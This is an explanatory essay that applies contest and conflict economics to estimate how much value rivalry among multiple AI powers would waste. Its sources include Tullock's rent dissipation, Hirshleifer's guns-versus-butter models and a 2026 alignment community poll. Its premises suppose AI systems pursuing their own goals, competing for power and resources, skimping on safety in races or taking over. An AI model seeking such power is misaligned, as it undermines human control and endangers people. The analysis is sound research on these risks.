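# How much value conflict between competing AI powers would destroy

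## The question and how the loss is counted

Artificial intelligence may come to control a large part of the world's wealth, industry and military force, or help its owners control it. If several AI systems or AI-backed organisations hold such power at once and want to use it differently, they have reason to compete for land, energy, computing hardware and, later, resources beyond Earth. Rivals pay for weapons, guards and lobbyists, some may go to war, and any of them may neglect safety to get ahead. Economists have studied contests, bargaining and races for decades, mostly among firms and states. Their models can be used to estimate how much of the future's value such rivalry would destroy, although no one has measured the total.

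A world is multipolar if several AI systems or AI-backed actors hold power and none can overrule the rest, and unipolar if one can. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry for AI safety researchers, links the idea to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and defines it more loosely, as any scenario where no single AI or agent takes over the world. Other writers count only the AI systems. *The Polarity Problem* is about whether one superintelligence will shape the future or several will, through friendly or hostile dealings with each other. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a "singleton", one AI that controls everything, with a long period in which many AIs have roughly equal power.

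The broader definition suits an economic question because the competitors could be AI systems that pursue their own goals, companies that own powerful AI, or states that use it to govern, produce and fight. Who is in charge affects how well the parties can bargain and how much they care about a disaster, but the loss is counted the same way in each case. A soldier's wage and a drone's electricity both count as losses because they are resources that someone could have used for something else.

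### The June 2026 poll

In June 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to instil compassion for all sentient beings in AI systems, polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum on a version of this question. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) listed seven disputed claims about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The last claim was that multipolar worlds "will compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved".

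The fullest argument for a large loss came from Paolo Bova, an economics researcher at Modeling Cooperation, a team that builds computational models of competition over AI. Bova began with worlds in which humans control their AI systems but might still lose that control. In most models of AI races, as Bova read them, competition between rivals destroys most of the future's value, at least in the worst cases. Bova granted that a single ruler could also ruin the future by locking in a danger that nobody else could remove. The added dangers with several rivals are that they skimp on safety even when each would bear much of the harm, and that a rival who feels threatened enough may start a destructive conflict. If the AI systems are in control, faster optimisation could make all this worse, but it could also help, since sophisticated AI systems might build ways to coordinate, just as states might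 agree to verify each other's conduct. Bova leaned towards expecting AI systems to do worse than governments.

Yet Bova registered 80 percent disagreement with the statement, possibly because of its wording. Tidmarsh explained under the poll that full agreement meant "definitely true", and someone can think that rivalry destroys nearly everything in the worst cases while doubting that it will. A commenter called PipFoweraker complained that "will" is not "could".

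Ozzie Gooen, who commented five days before Bova, was less worried. Gooen wrote under the poll by Brazilek and colleagues that "halfway-reasonable" competitors could use smart AIs to negotiate for them. This is a good reason to expect less fighting, but a weaker one to expect less spending, since a party that knows it will have to negotiate may arm first to get better terms. A settlement over territory also doesn't slow anyone down in a race unless the deal limits speed.

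The poll records opinion, so even vote totals wouldn't measure the loss. CaML's September report, *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, has no totals for this statement because it covers a later set of fifteen polls, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, which drew 1,444 votes. One reader of that later set objected that the same person could answer anything from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how the terms were defined. The multipolar statement has the same weakness. "Net value" could mean resources, happiness or the voter's own ideals, and "compete away" could cover an arms budget, a war or an accident.

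### Transfers and waste

Much of what rivals fear from one another destroys no value. If one power takes a tenth of another's land without damaging it, the taker gains as much as the victim loses. Economists call this a transfer. Waste is whatever the parties use up or break while trying to bring about or prevent the transfer.

Gordon Tullock drew the distinction in a 1967 article on tariffs, monopolies and theft. Art Carden illustrates it in Econlib's *Transfers Rather Than Transactions* with a theft from his own family. Thieves smashed a car window and stole the wallets inside. The stolen cash is no loss to society, because somebody else now spends it. The window is a loss, and so are the hours the family needed to cancel credit cards and whatever the thieves could have made with the same time and tools. Tullock's *The Cost of Transfers* (1971) applies the distinction to charity, government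 redistribution, bargaining and war, where people use resources to obtain or resist a transfer. The inclusion of bargaining bears directly on Gooen's hope.

The lawyer and economist Richard Posner applied the idea to firms that seek a monopoly. In an example from his *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), ten firms compete for a monopoly worth $1 million, each with the same chance of getting it. A firm that cares only about its average return will spend up to $100,000 on that chance. If all ten do so, they spend $1 million in total, the monopoly's full value, though the winner spends only $100,000. Posner thought the cost had escaped notice for so long because most of it falls on the firms that fail.

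Economists call such a competition a contest, meaning that every party pays for its effort whether it wins or loses. The prize, V, is what the competitors contend for, valued in the same units as their effort. The dissipation rate, D, is their total spending divided by V:

D = total spending / V

In Posner's example, D is 1 because he assumes that anyone may enter the competition and that the price of effort does not rise as competitors buy more of it. Other assumptions give other values of D.

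The rules of a contest can also turn waste into a transfer. When Posner wrote, the American regulator awarded each television licence to the applicant who made the best case at a formal hearing, and applicants spent real resources on the hearings. Posner pointed out that an auction would replace that spending with a payment, which uses up no resources. A bribe is also a transfer, but Posner argued that bribery shifts the contest, because people then spend resources on becoming the official who takes the bribes.

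Some competitive spending leaves something useful behind. American regulators used to hold air fares above cost, so airlines competed for passengers with better service until the extra expense had used up the extra profit. Passengers valued the service, but at less than it cost, and Posner conceded in a footnote that the loss was not all "pure waste". *Social costs of monopoly and regulation*, a later article in the *Southern Economic Journal*, re-examined the airline case and found that counting all such spending as loss can lead to serious overestimates. The same is true of AI. A company that builds a power station to overtake its rival can still use it after the race, whereas a missile interceptor has little use in a world at peace. If a fifth of rivals' spending produces value they would have wanted anyway, only the other four-fifths is waste.

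### The arithmetic

Rivals seldom contend for everything that exists. Some resources cost more to seize than they are worth, and some, such as a published proof, cannot be taken from one party by another at all. Call the part of all resources that force, speed or influence can take from one party and give to another the contestable share. Multiplying it by the dissipation rate gives the share of all resources that goes into competing, written a:

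a = contestable share × D

Suppose a tenth of all resources is contestable and rivals spend half the value of what they contend for. Then a is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the contest uses up 5 percent of the world's resources, though it looks ruinous when measured against the prize alone. Even if the rivals spent the full value of the prize, a would only reach 10 percent. For spending alone to destroy 90 percent of everything, nearly all resources would have to be contestable and the rivals would have to spend nearly their full value.

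The length of the contest also matters. Zoe L, another commenter on the poll by Brazilek and colleagues, expected fierce competition in the short term and then either a dominant winner or more cooperation. StanislavKrym expected the rivals to give way to "Consensus-1", a joint AI system that replaces the competing American and Chinese ones in the scenario *AI 2027*. If income is steady and the parties spend half of it on their rivalry for ten years out of a thousand, a is 0.5 percent. But a disaster during those ten years could also destroy the value of the other 990.

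So spending is only one entry in the account. Let d be the share of the remaining resources that fighting destroys. Let h be the proportional fall in the chance of avoiding disaster, compared with a world in which the same parties coordinate. If coordinated parties would have a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster and competing ones have 72 percent, then h is 1 − 0.72/0.90, or 20 percent. The total loss is

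loss = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − d)(1 − h)

The formula applies the three losses in order. Out of every 100 units of resources, competitors spend 5 on the contest, which leaves 95. If fighting destroys 2 percent of those, 93.1 remain. The parties live to use them only 80 percent as often as they would have under coordination, so on average 74.5 units are left, a loss of 25.5 percent. Adding the three percentages (5, 2 and 20) would give 27, which is slightly too high because it counts some resources as lost twice.

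For the loss to exceed the poll's 90 percent, the numbers must be much more extreme. If a is 5 percent and d is 2 percent, h would have to be above 89 percent, meaning that competition would remove about nine-tenths of a coordinated world's chance of surviving. The loss also passes 90 percent if a, d and h are all moderately bad, at 54 percent each. In these terms, Bova's argument is mainly about h, partly about d and hardly about a, while Gooen's is mostly about d, so the two commenters disagreed less than their conclusions suggest.

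The formula makes two simplifications. First, it treats value as proportional to resources, so half the resources can do half the good. Someone who would be nearly as content with one galaxy as with two would estimate less harm from spending and fighting. Second, it counts every disaster as a total loss of value, though some disasters would leave a good deal of it.

The loss is measured against a coordinated world, where the same parties hold the same goals but use no resources to take from each other, never fight, and handle shared dangers together. This differs from a unipolar world, where a single ruler might avoid all the losses from rivalry and still do something terrible, as Bova noted. A 25 percent loss under competition therefore would not show that a single ruler would do 25 percent better, or any better.

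### Whose loss it is

The loss is counted by the competitors' own values. A resource is saved if some competitor can still use it for whatever it wants. Only this reading lets a transfer count as no loss, and even then only approximately, because, as Posner remarked, stolen goods may be worth less to the thief than to the victim. Parties with different goals share no natural unit of value, so the loss has to be measured in resources instead.

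Anyone who cares about only one side will calculate a much larger loss. In the example above, a party that ends up with 40 percent of what survives has 0.40 × 74.5, or about 30 units, while a sole owner in the coordinated world would have had 100. Of the roughly 70 missing units, sharing accounts for 60 and conflict for about 10. Gooen thought it likely that people would settle on AI arrangements that lose 90 percent of the value of Gooen's own preferred ones, and called this "very much a values question", separate from whether the world is multipolar or unipolar. The distinction matters because a voter who mixed the two could agree with CaML's statement without believing that rivals waste anything.

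Competition might also change what the survivors want. Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, described a fear that AI systems which act on human values will lose ground to systems that pursue only growth and power, until no human values are left. People also describe this as competition eating away the values, but it works by selection, and the resources could all survive and serve other ends. Millidge doubted that such pressure destroys all value and cited evidence from nature, starting with bacteria and plankton, which already live under intense competition. Whether or not he is right, a, d and h do not include this kind of loss.

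Suffering is even harder to account for. Dawn Drescher chose the strongest available level of agreement with the statement and still found it too weak, because Drescher considers vast suffering far more likely in a multipolar world and far worse than losing 90 percent of value. Tidmarsh conceded that such risks "break the scale". The formula cannot represent a future with more misery than good either. Such a future is worse than an empty one, so its loss would be greater than 1, which the formula cannot produce when a, d and h are between 0 and 1.

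## Spending to win a prize of fixed size

Posner's ten firms together spent the full value of the monopoly, and early writers on contests took that to be the normal outcome. When Tullock wrote *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* in 1967, many studies had found that monopolies and tariffs did very little harm. Robert Mundell had warned in 1962 that people would conclude economics no longer mattered unless somebody re-examined the methods behind those studies. Tullock argued that the loss should also include the resources people use to win or resist a transfer. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) points out that Tullock assumed these resources were worth as much as the prize, and that Anne Krueger and Posner did the same when they estimated the loss.

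Krueger wrote in 1974 that firms seeking import licences travel to the capital, move their offices there, hire officials' relatives, or give officials jobs when they retire (quoted in Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*). She also came across Turkish exporters who shipped stones and dumped them overboard to collect an export subsidy.

The assumption of full spending was convenient because governments have little reason to publish figures on how people compete for their favours. Economists used the value of the favour to estimate the loss instead. Applied to AI powers, this assumption would put D at 1, meaning that conflict would destroy all the contestable value. But Tullock came to doubt the assumption because people seemed to spend much less on political favours than the favours were worth. In his 1980 model, rational competitors usually spend less in total than the prize is worth.

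### From effort to a chance of winning

A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. Tullock's formula gives side i, which makes effort x_i, the chance

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_N^r)

where N is the number of competitors. The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. At r = 1 the contest works like a raffle, and somebody with 60 of the 100 tickets wins 60 percent of the time. The same lead of 60 to 40 wins 69 percent of the time at r = 2, 88 percent at r = 5 and 98 percent at r = 10. At r = 0 effort makes no difference. For competitors who care only about averages, p_i can just as well be a share of the prize, so the formula also covers rivals who divide a territory according to their strength.

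Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, interpret r as a measure of noise. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the best performance wins. The more this factor varies, the more often the side making less effort wins, and the lower r is.

Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, describe Tullock's formula and its generalisations as by far the most popular choice for contests with a limited number of competitors. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, showed which assumptions lead to the formula. The key one, independence from irrelevant alternatives, is that the odds between any two competitors depend only on the efforts of those two. The formula also requires that two competitors who swap efforts swap their chances of winning, and that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves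 all the chances unchanged.

AI powers could break any of these assumptions. If a third state takes the weaker side, the odds between the first two change. A state that already holds the disputed ground has an advantage at equal effort, which Jia and colleagues represent by giving its effort extra weight. The scale of effort may matter too. Skaperdas also derived a formula in which chances depend on the difference between efforts instead of their ratio. Having 2 drones against 1 gives the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000 under the ratio formula, but the same odds as 1,001 against 1,000 under the difference formula. A side with no drones is certain to lose to an armed rival under the ratio formula. It keeps some chance under the common version of the difference formula, so it has less reason to start arming.

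Jia and colleagues report a proof by Baye and Hoppe that two common models of research competition have the same mathematics as the raffle. In the first, each firm pays for a number of independent experiments, and the best result wins the patent. A firm's chance of winning is then its share of all the experiments, which is Tullock's formula with r = 1. In the second, firms race to be first. If the firms are patient and doubling a firm's spending doubles its chance of a breakthrough in any given month, r is again 1. It falls below 1 if doubling the spending less than doubles that chance.

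### What equal rivals spend

Suppose that N competitors all value the prize at V, choose their efforts at the same moment, pay 1 for each unit of effort and care only about their average return. Take one of them, with effort x. Raise each of its rivals' efforts to the power r and call the sum R. Its expected gain is

V·x^r / (x^r + R) − x

It should add effort until one more unit brings in only as much as it costs. The unit costs 1, and differentiating the first term gives what it brings in, so at the best choice

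r·V·x^(r−1)·R / (x^r + R)² = 1

The competitors are all alike, so look for an equilibrium in which they choose the same x and none of them can gain by changing it alone. R is then (N − 1)·x^r, and x^r + R is N·x^r. After substitution only one power of x survives, and each competitor spends

x = rV(N − 1)/N²

Multiplying by N for total spending and dividing by V gives the dissipation rate:

D = r(N − 1)/N

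Each competitor wins V/N on average. If the formula told it to spend more than that, it would do better to stay at home, so the formula holds only while r is at most N/(N − 1). For a prize of 100 and r = 1, the results are:

| Competitors | Each spends | Total spending | D | Average gain for each | Highest r at which the formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 67% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
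| 10 | 9 | 90 | 90% | 1 | 1.11 |

Ten competitors therefore waste 90 percent of the prize, compared with 100 percent in Posner's analysis. To see why, suppose Posner's ten firms each buy 100,000 raffle tickets at a dollar apiece, for a prize of $1 million. Each ticket is worth a dollar on average. But a firm that buys one more ticket also makes the 100,000 it already holds slightly less likely to win, so the extra dollar brings in only about 90 cents. All the firms therefore have reason to cut back, and they stop at 90,000 tickets each. This effect is negligible for a firm with a tiny share of the tickets, so the waste approaches Posner's 100 percent as the number of competitors grows.

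With two rivals, D is r/2. At r = 0.2, where the outcome is mostly luck, they spend 10 percent of the prize between them. At r = 1.9, each spends 47.5 for an even chance of winning 100, which leaves an average gain of 2.5. At r = 2, each spends 50 and the average gain is zero. Having only two AI powers therefore doesn't guarantee low waste. Two rivals at r = 1.8 waste 90 percent of the prize, the same share as ten rivals at r = 1.

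Above r = 2, the formula implies that each rival spends more than it can expect to win, so it no longer applies. Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021) studied these high exponents in *From Monopoly to Competition* by asking which rules the organisers of competing contests would choose to get the most effort. They treated r as a measure of how well an organiser can observe effort, and found that any exponent of 2 or more achieves this, because at r = 2 the contestants already spend as much as they can expect to win.

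### When the highest effort always wins

If r grows without limit, the side that exerts the most effort is certain to win, however small its lead. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers pay their bids too. In *The all-pay auction with complete information*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out how rational bidders behave.

Neither side can settle on a fixed bid. If one side plans to bid 60 for a prize of 100, the other will bid 61, and the first will then prefer 62. Near 100, winning is no longer worth the bid and one side drops to zero, but then its rival needs to bid only 1, and the bids start rising again. Two equal rivals therefore each pick a bid at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. A bid of 30 then wins 30 percent of the time, so it brings in 30 on average, the same as the amount spent. Every other bid in the range also breaks even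 on average, so neither side can do better by bidding differently.

Each rival bids 50 on average, so their combined spending averages the full value of the prize and neither expects a net gain. They may spend much less or much more in any single contest, and in half of all contests their bids total more than 100. Both rivals would then look foolish in hindsight, even though each followed the best available policy.

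Adding bidders doesn't raise average total spending. With three equal rivals there are many equilibria, including one in which a rival stays out altogether, but expected total spending is 100 in all of them. Rational players can't together spend more than the prize on average, because any of them can bid nothing and lose nothing, so D can't exceed 1 in these models. People in laboratory contests sometimes do spend more than the prize on average.

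### Unequal rivals and rising costs

Real rivals are seldom equal. Suppose that one values the prize at v1 and the other at v2, and that r is 1. Each side again adds effort until the last unit just pays for itself, which gives two conditions. With X for total spending,

v1·x2/X² = 1 and v2·x1/X² = 1

The rivals' efforts therefore stand in the same proportion as their valuations, and solving for the total gives

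X = v1v2/(v1 + v2)

Two rivals who both value the prize at 100 spend 50 between them. If one of them values it at only 60, the total falls to 37.5, and at 20 it falls to 16.7. The keener side also spends less, about 14 against the rival who values the prize at 20 compared with 25 against an equal, because that is enough to make it the likely winner. Jia and colleagues describe how organisers who want effort can counter this by giving extra weight to the weaker contestant. Anyone who wants less waste would instead leave the favourite's advantage alone.

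AI powers may want the same resources equally but differ in how cheaply they can fight for them. Baye and colleagues note that a difference in ability works like a difference in valuation, since a side that pays twice as much for each unit of effort behaves like one that values the prize half as much. The bill is different, though, because the weaker side's effort is expensive. If its unit cost is c times its rival's and r is 1, the two sides end up paying equal amounts, and

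D = 2c/(1 + c)²

D is 50 percent when the rivals' costs are equal. It is still 44 percent when one side's costs are double the other's, and it falls to 17 percent when they are ten times the other's.

Inequality reduces spending even more in an all-pay auction. If one side values the prize at 100 and the other at 60, the stronger side never needs to bid above 60, so it picks a bid at random between 0 and 60, averaging 30. The weaker side stays out 40 percent of the time and otherwise bids the same way, for an overall average of 18. Together they spend 48 on average, while two sides that both valued the prize at 100 would spend 100. With valuations of 100 and 20, the total is only 12, less than the 16.7 the same rivals would spend in a raffle. Spending is equal in the two contests when the weaker side values the prize at about 41 percent of the stronger side's valuation. Below that point,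 a more decisive contest wastes less because the weaker side stays out so often.

Extra challengers don't always increase total spending either. Baye and colleagues found that when one strong bidder faces several equally matched weaker challengers, expected spending is highest if only one of them takes part.

Spending also depends on whether effort gets more expensive as a competitor buys more of it. Suppose that effort x costs x^k, with k above 1, so that at k = 2 doubling the effort quadruples the bill. Write y for the bill. Then x^r is the same thing as y^(r/k), and the contest is the old one with r/k in place of r:

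D = (r/k)(N − 1)/N

At r = 1 and k = 2, two rivals spend 25 percent of the prize instead of 50, and ten spend 45 percent instead of 90. If costs rise because competition for the same chips lets the chipmaker charge more, part of the spending is a transfer to the chipmaker, so even less is wasted.

This relief depends on chance helping to decide the winner. In an all-pay auction only the ranking of efforts matters, so competitors can treat the amount they spend as their bid, and equal rivals still spend the full value of the prize between them. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, reach a similar result for spending that serves only to show observers how able a competitor already is. If signalling becomes more expensive, competitors do less of it but spend more on each unit, and with the usual kind of cost function the two effects cancel exactly. In their basic model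 the wasted fraction is β/(β + σ), where β measures how fast rewards grow with perceived ability and σ measures how fast the cost of a given signal falls with true ability. When N candidates compete for a number of prizes, waste rises with N and falls with the number of prizes. In one special case it is (N − 1)/N, the same as in Tullock's raffle. An AI company that runs a costly demonstration to impress investors or frighten a rival is signalling in this sense, and making demonstrations more expensive wouldn't reduce the waste.

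### Moving in turn

So far every competitor has chosen without seeing what the others do. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) analyzes contests at r = 1 in which competitors move one after another and each sees how much the earlier ones have committed. The order makes no difference for two equal rivals, who still spend half the prize. With three, total spending rises from 67 percent of the prize to 79 percent. Four spend 91 percent and five spend 96 percent, a level that takes 24 competitors when all move at once.

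Heavy spending by an early mover makes the contest less attractive to later movers, who cut back, but by less than the early mover added. If they cut back by more, the early mover could spend more and win a larger share of the prize while total spending fell, and it would keep doing so until that was no longer possible. With three competitors moving in turn for a prize of 100, Hinnosaar's equations give efforts of 35.9, 26.3 and 16.7, and average gains of 9.6, 7.0 and 4.5. Each would gain 11.1 if all three moved at the same time, so moving in turn leaves even the first mover worse off.

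Hinnosaar concluded that 5 to 10 competitors are enough to bring spending very close to the full prize, which partly supports the early claim. In a large contest where all N competitors move at once, the unspent part of the prize is roughly proportional to 1/N. When they move in turn, each additional competitor roughly halves the unspent part.

This result is an argument against some kinds of openness among AI powers. A public register of data-centre construction would let each company see what its rivals had already committed, and in this model total spending would rise. But the model assumes that each competitor acts once, at a time known to all, and can't take its effort back. A company that could later cancel its orders would not deter rivals by placing them. Hinnosaar also left out private information, so the model doesn't cover competitors that arm because they mistakenly fear what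 a rival might be hiding.

### Contests of many rounds

Rivals often meet more than once before anybody wins. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two equally able players who fight a series of battles and choose a new level of effort for each one. The prize is awarded according to the record of wins. The paper proves that expected spending is always less than the full prize if the contest could end after a finite number of battles. The proof also covers contests that might go on forever, such as a tug-of-war in which a player must get several wins ahead. It requires luck to play a fair part in each battle, which means that r in Tullock's formula can be at most 1.

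A best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, with r = 1 in each battle, shows what holds spending down. If each side has won one battle, the third is an ordinary contest for 100, in which each side spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25.

In the second battle, one side is ahead. The leader gets 100 if it wins and an expected 25 if it loses, so winning is worth 75 to it. If the laggard wins, it reaches the deciding battle, which is worth 25 to it, and if it loses, it gets nothing. By the formula above, the two sides spend 75 × 25/100 = 18.75 in total, about 14 from the leader and 5 from the laggard, and the leader wins three times out of four.

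The laggard gives up, or nearly does, because catching up would only lead to another battle that it would have to spend on. The leader can then spend less too. Both sides know what a lead will be worth, and each spends 16.4 in the opening battle. If spending on the deciding battle is weighted by the one-in-four chance that it takes place, total spending is 64, which is more than the 50 of a single battle but far below 100.

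Discouragement is stronger in a tug-of-war, where a player wins by getting a set number of victories ahead. Deng and colleagues found that a player with a large enough lead is almost sure to win even when the finish is far off, because each victory makes the next one more valuable to the leader relative to the laggard. However large the required margin, spending stays below a fixed ceiling that is smaller than the prize. They attribute this to the fact that most familiar formats count only the number of wins and ignore their order, so an early victory never stops counting.

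Fragile leads have the opposite effect. If the prize goes to the first player to win a long run of battles in a row, one defeat erases the leader's progress. The laggard therefore always has a reason to fight, and the players together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth. The same happens in a long tug-of-war that may reset to zero at random after any battle. More generally, Deng and colleagues proved that two players spend nearly the prize's full value if and only if the contest is almost certain to include a moment when one player's prospects are nearly worthless and another moment when the other player's are.

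The model's main application is competition under changing technology. An incumbent has a large advantage in each round, but occasional shocks reopen the contest, and over enough rounds a rival will overthrow the incumbent. Nokia lost its lead in mobile phones when smartphones arrived, and Kodak lost its lead in photography to digital imaging. With enough rounds and a large enough incumbent advantage, rivals together spend nearly the full value of the prize on a position that none of them can expect to keep.

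### What would make an AI contest decisive

Nobody knows what value of r fits a contest between AI powers, but in these models spending also depends on how much the loser gets. Suppose two rivals contend for 100 and the loser is sure to keep 30. The winner gets 70, so they are fighting over the difference of 40, and at r = 1 they spend 20 in total. If the loser gets nothing, they spend 50. The loser would get little if all customers wanted the best system, or if a weapon allowed its first owner to disarm everyone else. The loser would keep more in a market that rewarded several different systems.

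Because software can be copied, a slightly better AI system can serve as many people as there is hardware to run it on. A small lead in quality can therefore take a whole market, which means a high r. But rivals may copy the system too, by stealing it or by training their own systems on its answers. The winner then can't keep what it has won, which lowers V. The lead also becomes fragile, which keeps laggards in the contest. Easy imitation could thus shrink the prize and raise the fraction of it that rivals spend.

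Leads could also compound, for instance if better AI systems speed up the work on their successors. In a raffle, a side that puts in 10 percent more effort than the other wins 52 percent of the time. If feedback raises the strength ratio of 1.1 to the fifth power by the time the contest is settled, the contest behaves as if r were 5, and the same side wins 62 percent of the time. At the twentieth power, it wins 87 percent of the time. Research by independent experiments, the case that justified r = 1, has no such feedback.

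Compounding makes the two sides spend earlier, but it does not necessarily raise the total. If the first victory in the best-of-three contest settled everything, each side would spend 25 on the opening battle instead of 16.4, and nothing afterwards, so the total would fall from 64 to 50. But if effort also had more influence on who won that opening battle, with r = 2, the two sides would together spend 100 on it, the full value of the prize.

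These results all assume evenly matched rivals. Making the contest perfectly decisive raises D from 50 percent to 100 percent for such rivals, but lowers it from 17 percent to 10 percent when one side must spend ten times as much as the other for each unit of effort.

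## Choosing between producing and taking

The last section assumed that the rivals' spending didn't change the size of the prize. In practice, steel and labour that go into missiles can't also go into houses, so rivals who arm leave themselves less to fight over. Economists call the choice between arming and producing "guns versus butter", where butter stands for anything the parties want for its own sake. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) credit Trygve Haavelmo with the first model of this choice, in 1954, and trace the version economists now use to Jack Hirshleifer, who published an early form in 1988.

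Each party in the model owns some resources and divides them between guns and butter. All the butter goes into a common pool, and a contest success function splits the pool according to how many guns each party has. These economists call this anarchy, meaning that there are no police or courts, so each party has only its own guns to rely on.

### How heavily equal rivals arm

Suppose N parties each own R units of resources, and party i spends G_i of them on guns. Each remaining unit makes one unit of butter. The pool of butter, B, is then NR minus everyone's spending on guns, and party i can expect to get p_i·B, where p_i comes from Tullock's formula with decisiveness r.

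One more unit of guns raises p_i but takes a unit of butter out of the pool. The party bears only its own share, p_i, of that loss, and its rivals bear the rest. It should therefore go on arming until

(rise in p_i from one more unit of guns) × B = p_i

If every party spends the same amount G, then p_i is 1/N, B is N(R − G), and one more unit of guns raises p_i by r(N − 1)/(N²G). Substituting these gives r(N − 1)(R − G) = G, so the share of resources that goes into arming is

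G/R = r(N − 1)/(1 + r(N − 1))

Garfinkel and Skaperdas found that two parties spend a share r/(1 + r) of their resources on guns. At r = 1, that share is 50 percent for two parties, 80 percent for five and 90 percent for ten.

These are the same percentages as in a raffle for a fixed prize worth everything the parties could have produced, because two changes to the model cancel out at r = 1. Rivals now share the loss of output when a party makes guns, which encourages arming, but the pool shrinks as guns accumulate, which discourages it. In a decisive contest, the shrinking pool matters more. At r = 2, two rivals put 67 percent of their resources into guns, compared with 100 percent for the fixed prize. When luck mostly decides the outcome, the shared loss matters more, and at r = 0.2 they put 17 percent into guns instead of 10.

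Newcomers also bring resources. *Production Conflict Models* contrasts this with the fixed-prize contest, where a new competitor adds only another claim on the prize. But at r = 1 the new resources don't increase the total amount of butter. Two parties with 100 units each produce 100 units of butter in total. Ten parties with 100 units each also produce 100, because they put the other 900 units into guns.

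### Secure property and strong defence

Figures like these are far above what the world spends on its armed forces, which was about 2.3 percent of output in 2023 according to Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*. One obvious reason is that the model leaves all butter open to seizure. Suppose instead that only the contestable share of each party's butter goes into the pool and the party keeps the rest whatever happens. At r = 1, the condition for the best choice then gives

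G/R = contestable share × (N − 1)/N

This equals the contestable share times the dissipation rate, as in the first section, so that shortcut still works at r = 1 even though arming now shrinks the prize. If 10 percent of output is contestable, two parties spend 5 percent of their resources on guns and ten parties spend 9 percent. If 4.6 percent is contestable, two parties spend 2.3 percent.

Law is the usual way to make property secure, but it also moves some of the conflict into courts and legislatures. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that centralised states with laws and divided powers still save a great deal, because without them conflict would cost more and some markets wouldn't exist. AI powers inside one country could use its courts, but rival states, or AI systems that no court can punish, are closer to the model.

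Defence offers some security without law, since the defender usually has the advantage, though not always, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas note. To see how this affects arming, suppose that each of two equal parties must defend its own butter and can also attack the other's. A gun counts d times as much in defence as in attack, and r is 1. Working through the same steps gives

G/R = 2/(3 + d)

When neither attack nor defence has an advantage, d is 1 and the parties again spend half of what they have on guns. They spend a quarter if defence is five times as effective as attack, a tenth if it is 17 times as effective, and 57 percent if attack is twice as effective as defence. A modest defensive advantage therefore doesn't reduce spending on guns much if everything is open to attack.

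### The paradox of power

Wealth gives a party surprisingly little power in the basic model. Suppose one party owns 120 units and the other 80, and r is 1. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that each buys 50 guns, half the average endowment. An extra gun brings either party the same gain from the pool and reduces its butter production by the same amount, so the richer one has no reason to buy more. The richer party spends 42 percent of its resources on guns and the poorer one 63 percent. They produce 70 and 30 units of butter, but each ends up with 50.

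Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, named the effect and used it to explain why political struggles often move income from the rich to the poor. Hirshleifer also found that the richer side does better if the contest is decisive enough. With resources of 200 and 100, the two sides still split the pool equally at r = 1. At r = 4, the poorer side puts everything it has into guns and gets about 35 percent of the pool, slightly more than its third of the resources. At r = 6, it again puts everything into guns but gets only 25 percent. It has no resources left to match its rival, and at a high r that shortfall greatly reduces its share.

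The paradox also weakens when the parties need each other's work. In Hirshleifer's model, which Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, reproduces in code, productive efforts E1 and E2 combine to give total income

I = A(E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s

A measures general productivity. At s = 1 the two sides' efforts simply add up, and at higher s each side's work is worth more when the other side works too. Suppose the sides have resources of 200 and 100, and r = 1. When s rises from 1 to 2, the poorer side cuts the share of its resources it puts into guns from 75 percent to 61, because its scarce work becomes more valuable. The richer side's share of the income rises from half to 57 percent. Total arming falls only slightly, from 50 percent of all resources to 47, and between equal rivals this kind of complementarity doesn't reduce arming at all.

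Productivity can be a handicap too. Suppose both parties own 100 units of resources, but one makes four units of butter from each unit while the other makes one. The productive party has to give up four times as much butter for each gun, so it makes 42 units of guns and its rival makes 83. The rival then takes two-thirds of the pool. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, compares this with the repeated conquests of richer settled states by people from Central Asia. He also cautions that the less productive side is not always the stronger one under more general kinds of production.

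In this example, the productive party would gain by giving its technology away. It gets 83 units of butter when its rival lacks the technology. If the rival could also make four units of butter from each unit of resources, each party would buy 50 guns and get 200 units of butter. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a related result by Herschel Grossman, in which property owners benefit from funding a wage subsidy because workers then spend less time trying to seize their property. A leading AI company might have a similar reason to help a laggard earn more from peaceful work. The argument is much weaker if most of the leader's output is already secure, or if the gift is an AI system that can design weapons as easily as factories.

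### Whether power stays divided

So far the number of parties has been fixed, but one of them may end up ruling the rest. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) treats anarchy as an order that can last as long as the contest is not too decisive and each party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. The 2009 book version gives examples ranging from struggles between nations to gang warfare in Chicago and elephant seals fighting over females.

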